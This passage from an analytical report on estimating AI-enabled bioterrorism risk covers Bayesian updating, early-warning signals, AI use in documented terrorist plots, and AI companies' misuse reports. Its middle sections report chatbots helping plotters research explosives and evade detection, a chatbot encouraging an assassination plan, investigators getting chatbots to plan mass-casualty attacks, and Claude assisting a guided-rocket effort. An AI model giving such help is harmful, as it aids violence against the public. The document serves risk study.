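A quiet year therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.012 to 1. Ten quiet years favour it by 1.13 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in the lower rate from 50 to about 53 per cent. Reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 would take about 190 quiet years (ln(10) ÷ 0.012).

An epidemic would be much more informative than a quiet year, because it would be about five times as probable in a given year under the higher rate. A single epidemic would offset the evidence from more than 130 quiet years. But a method that gets most of its evidence from catastrophes is no help in preventing the first one. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but AI will change over 190 years.

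### Faster signals

Other evidence arrives sooner, and each kind bears on a particular part of the estimate:

| Signal | What it could change | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials with and without AI | Chance of success | Volunteers differ from attackers |
| Attempts to obtain materials | Number of attempts | Better detection also raises the count |
| Plots in which attackers used AI | Attempts or chance of success, depending on AI's role | Plotters use AI more as everybody does |
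| Misuse reports from AI companies | Attempts, and the share that companies stop | Companies choose which cases to publish |

Trials can be very informative about the question they test. In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three core tasks. If the true success rate with AI was 7 per cent, about the same as with the internet alone, that result was more than 100 times as likely as it would have been at 17 per cent. The eight-week trial distinguished between those two rates much better than two centuries without an event could distinguish between the epidemic forecasts. But a new trial should change only one term in the estimate, the chance of success for the people it tested.

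Attempts to obtain materials are rarer than test results but much more common than epidemics. START's database records about 3.8 biological events a year, including plots and efforts to acquire a weapon. If the underlying rate doubled, a year with eight events would become nearly six times as likely. About half of these events involve toxins, so analysts should separately count those that could lead to an epidemic. Because the public database ends in 2024, suppliers and police would probably notice a rise long before researchers did.

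Signals are more useful if somebody has decided in advance how to respond to them. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes the night in 2023 when a virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi's team had already agreed to alert the president once there was sustained spread between people. Hospital data showed no sign of it, so Panjabi advised waiting.

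He wants similar triggers for AI: evidence that somebody without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert, an order for a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience. He pairs each with an action, such as independent testing of models before release. The principle is sound, but governments need independent testing before the first trigger is met, because it is one of the main ways to find out whether novices can now solve such problems. They should save stricter measures for after the trigger is met.

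### AI in real plots

By late 2026, terrorists were clearly using chatbots. In October, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, reviewed plots in Europe and North America. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least 11 since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, although the analysis covers 12. In one recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning.

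A wider definition would raise the count, which excludes the November 2025 bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before that attack. ICCT also describes interviews in which Boko Haram militants told Cambridge University researchers that they used chatbots a lot, including to improve their weapons.

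Broekaert and Webber (Small Wars Journal, 2025) keep a database of plots planned with the help of AI. They found that attackers used AI to learn about explosives and how to avoid detection, to create pictures of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics through conversation. The German broadcaster DW lists attacks or foiled plots of this kind in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria.

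A chat log can prove that an attacker asked AI for help. To show that the help made a difference, an investigator would also need evidence that the answer was right, that the attacker acted on it, and that he would have failed with a search engine or a friend's advice. Court documents seldom include all of this evidence. After Guy Bartkus attacked a fertility clinic, the FBI alleged that he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. It made the allegation in a federal complaint against another man, whom it accused of supplying Bartkus with materials and conducting experiments with him. Given this alleged human help, the chat records alone can't establish whether the bombing depended on AI.

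AI may affect people's motivation as well as their skill. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had talked to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill the Queen. If such conversations encourage people to act, they raise the number of attempts, even when the chatbot gives no technical help.

A growing number of AI-assisted plots is weak evidence of growing danger, because plotters adopt everyday tools like everyone else. If 40 per cent of adults used chatbots for ordinary research, about 40 per cent of plotters probably would too, even if the chatbots didn't help them. A better test would compare the success rates of similar plots with and without AI, but 12 cases are too few for that. In Jensen and colleagues' data, about 9 per cent of mass-casualty plots achieved their aim. If AI had doubled that rate, two successes in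 12 AI-assisted plots would be only 1.4 times as probable as if AI had no effect.

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard and colleagues conclude from the known cases that AI makes terrorists' research more efficient without giving them new abilities. The CSIS brief similarly predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both views fit the evidence on conventional attacks, where instructions were already easy to find. They are less reassuring about biological weapons, because the known plots don't show what would happen if AI supplied a skill that terrorists lacked.

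In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer describes a test that the US Government Accountability Office ran in November 2026. The test is evidence of what popular chatbots will help with, not of what terrorists have achieved.

### Misuse reported by AI companies

AI companies can see attempts that never reach a court. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

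The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical, partly because the researcher used only Anthropic's weaker models. In another case, a newer model drafted a full grant application in about an hour. Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that research programmes linked to certain states want to use its models, but not as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

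These cases should therefore barely change an estimate for lone actors. They matter more for a broader estimate that includes states and laboratory accidents, since AI could speed up risky research by people who mean no harm.

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude instead of software engineers to work on a guided rocket, then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The case still shows a capable organisation using AI to diagnose its failures, something Aum Shinrikyo's biologists did badly.

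Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these reports, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Anthropic also believes that no company had previously published evidence of potential biological misuse on its own platform. The increase from no published cases to five therefore reflects a change in disclosure, and actual misuse may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. A 30-day search found about 35 research efforts linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. Analysts could follow a trend if companies repeated such searches with the same method and published how many accounts they had checked.

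### Common errors

Four mistakes are especially common in these estimates, and a reader can often spot them without redoing the work.

- **Mixing definitions.** The thresholds, attackers or periods differ between the numbers in a calculation. For example, someone might take Righetti's baseline of 0.15 per cent and the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5 per cent with AI, and announce a tenfold increase. Righetti's own increase is about sevenfold and the institute's is fivefold. The tenfold figure comes from comparing deliberate attacks by lone actors with epidemics of every human cause.

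- **Counting the same evidence twice.** Several sources or terms turn out to depend on one observation. DW quotes a December analysis from the publication Militant Wire about a "notable rise" in AI-assisted plots, and the same sentence appears in Small Wars Journal. That is one finding, not two. The mistake can also occur inside a model, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge when they warn that the spread of AI drives several of their pathways and could count more than once. A good check is to remove one piece of evidence and see how many terms change.

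- **Treating no attacks as no risk.** The estimate is zero, or it falls sharply after every quiet year. The report should instead give an upper bound and explain where its central figure comes from.

- **Raising every factor because one rose.** A single piece of news about AI pushes up all the terms together. Righetti's model has six, and doubling each of them would multiply expected deaths by 64, whereas doubling only the chance of laboratory success would double expected deaths. In his own scenario with AI, he raises laboratory success for everyone and the radicalization rate for people without biology doctorates. He leaves the number of people in each group, the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the deaths per epidemic unchanged, because better coaching in the laboratory is no reason to alter them.
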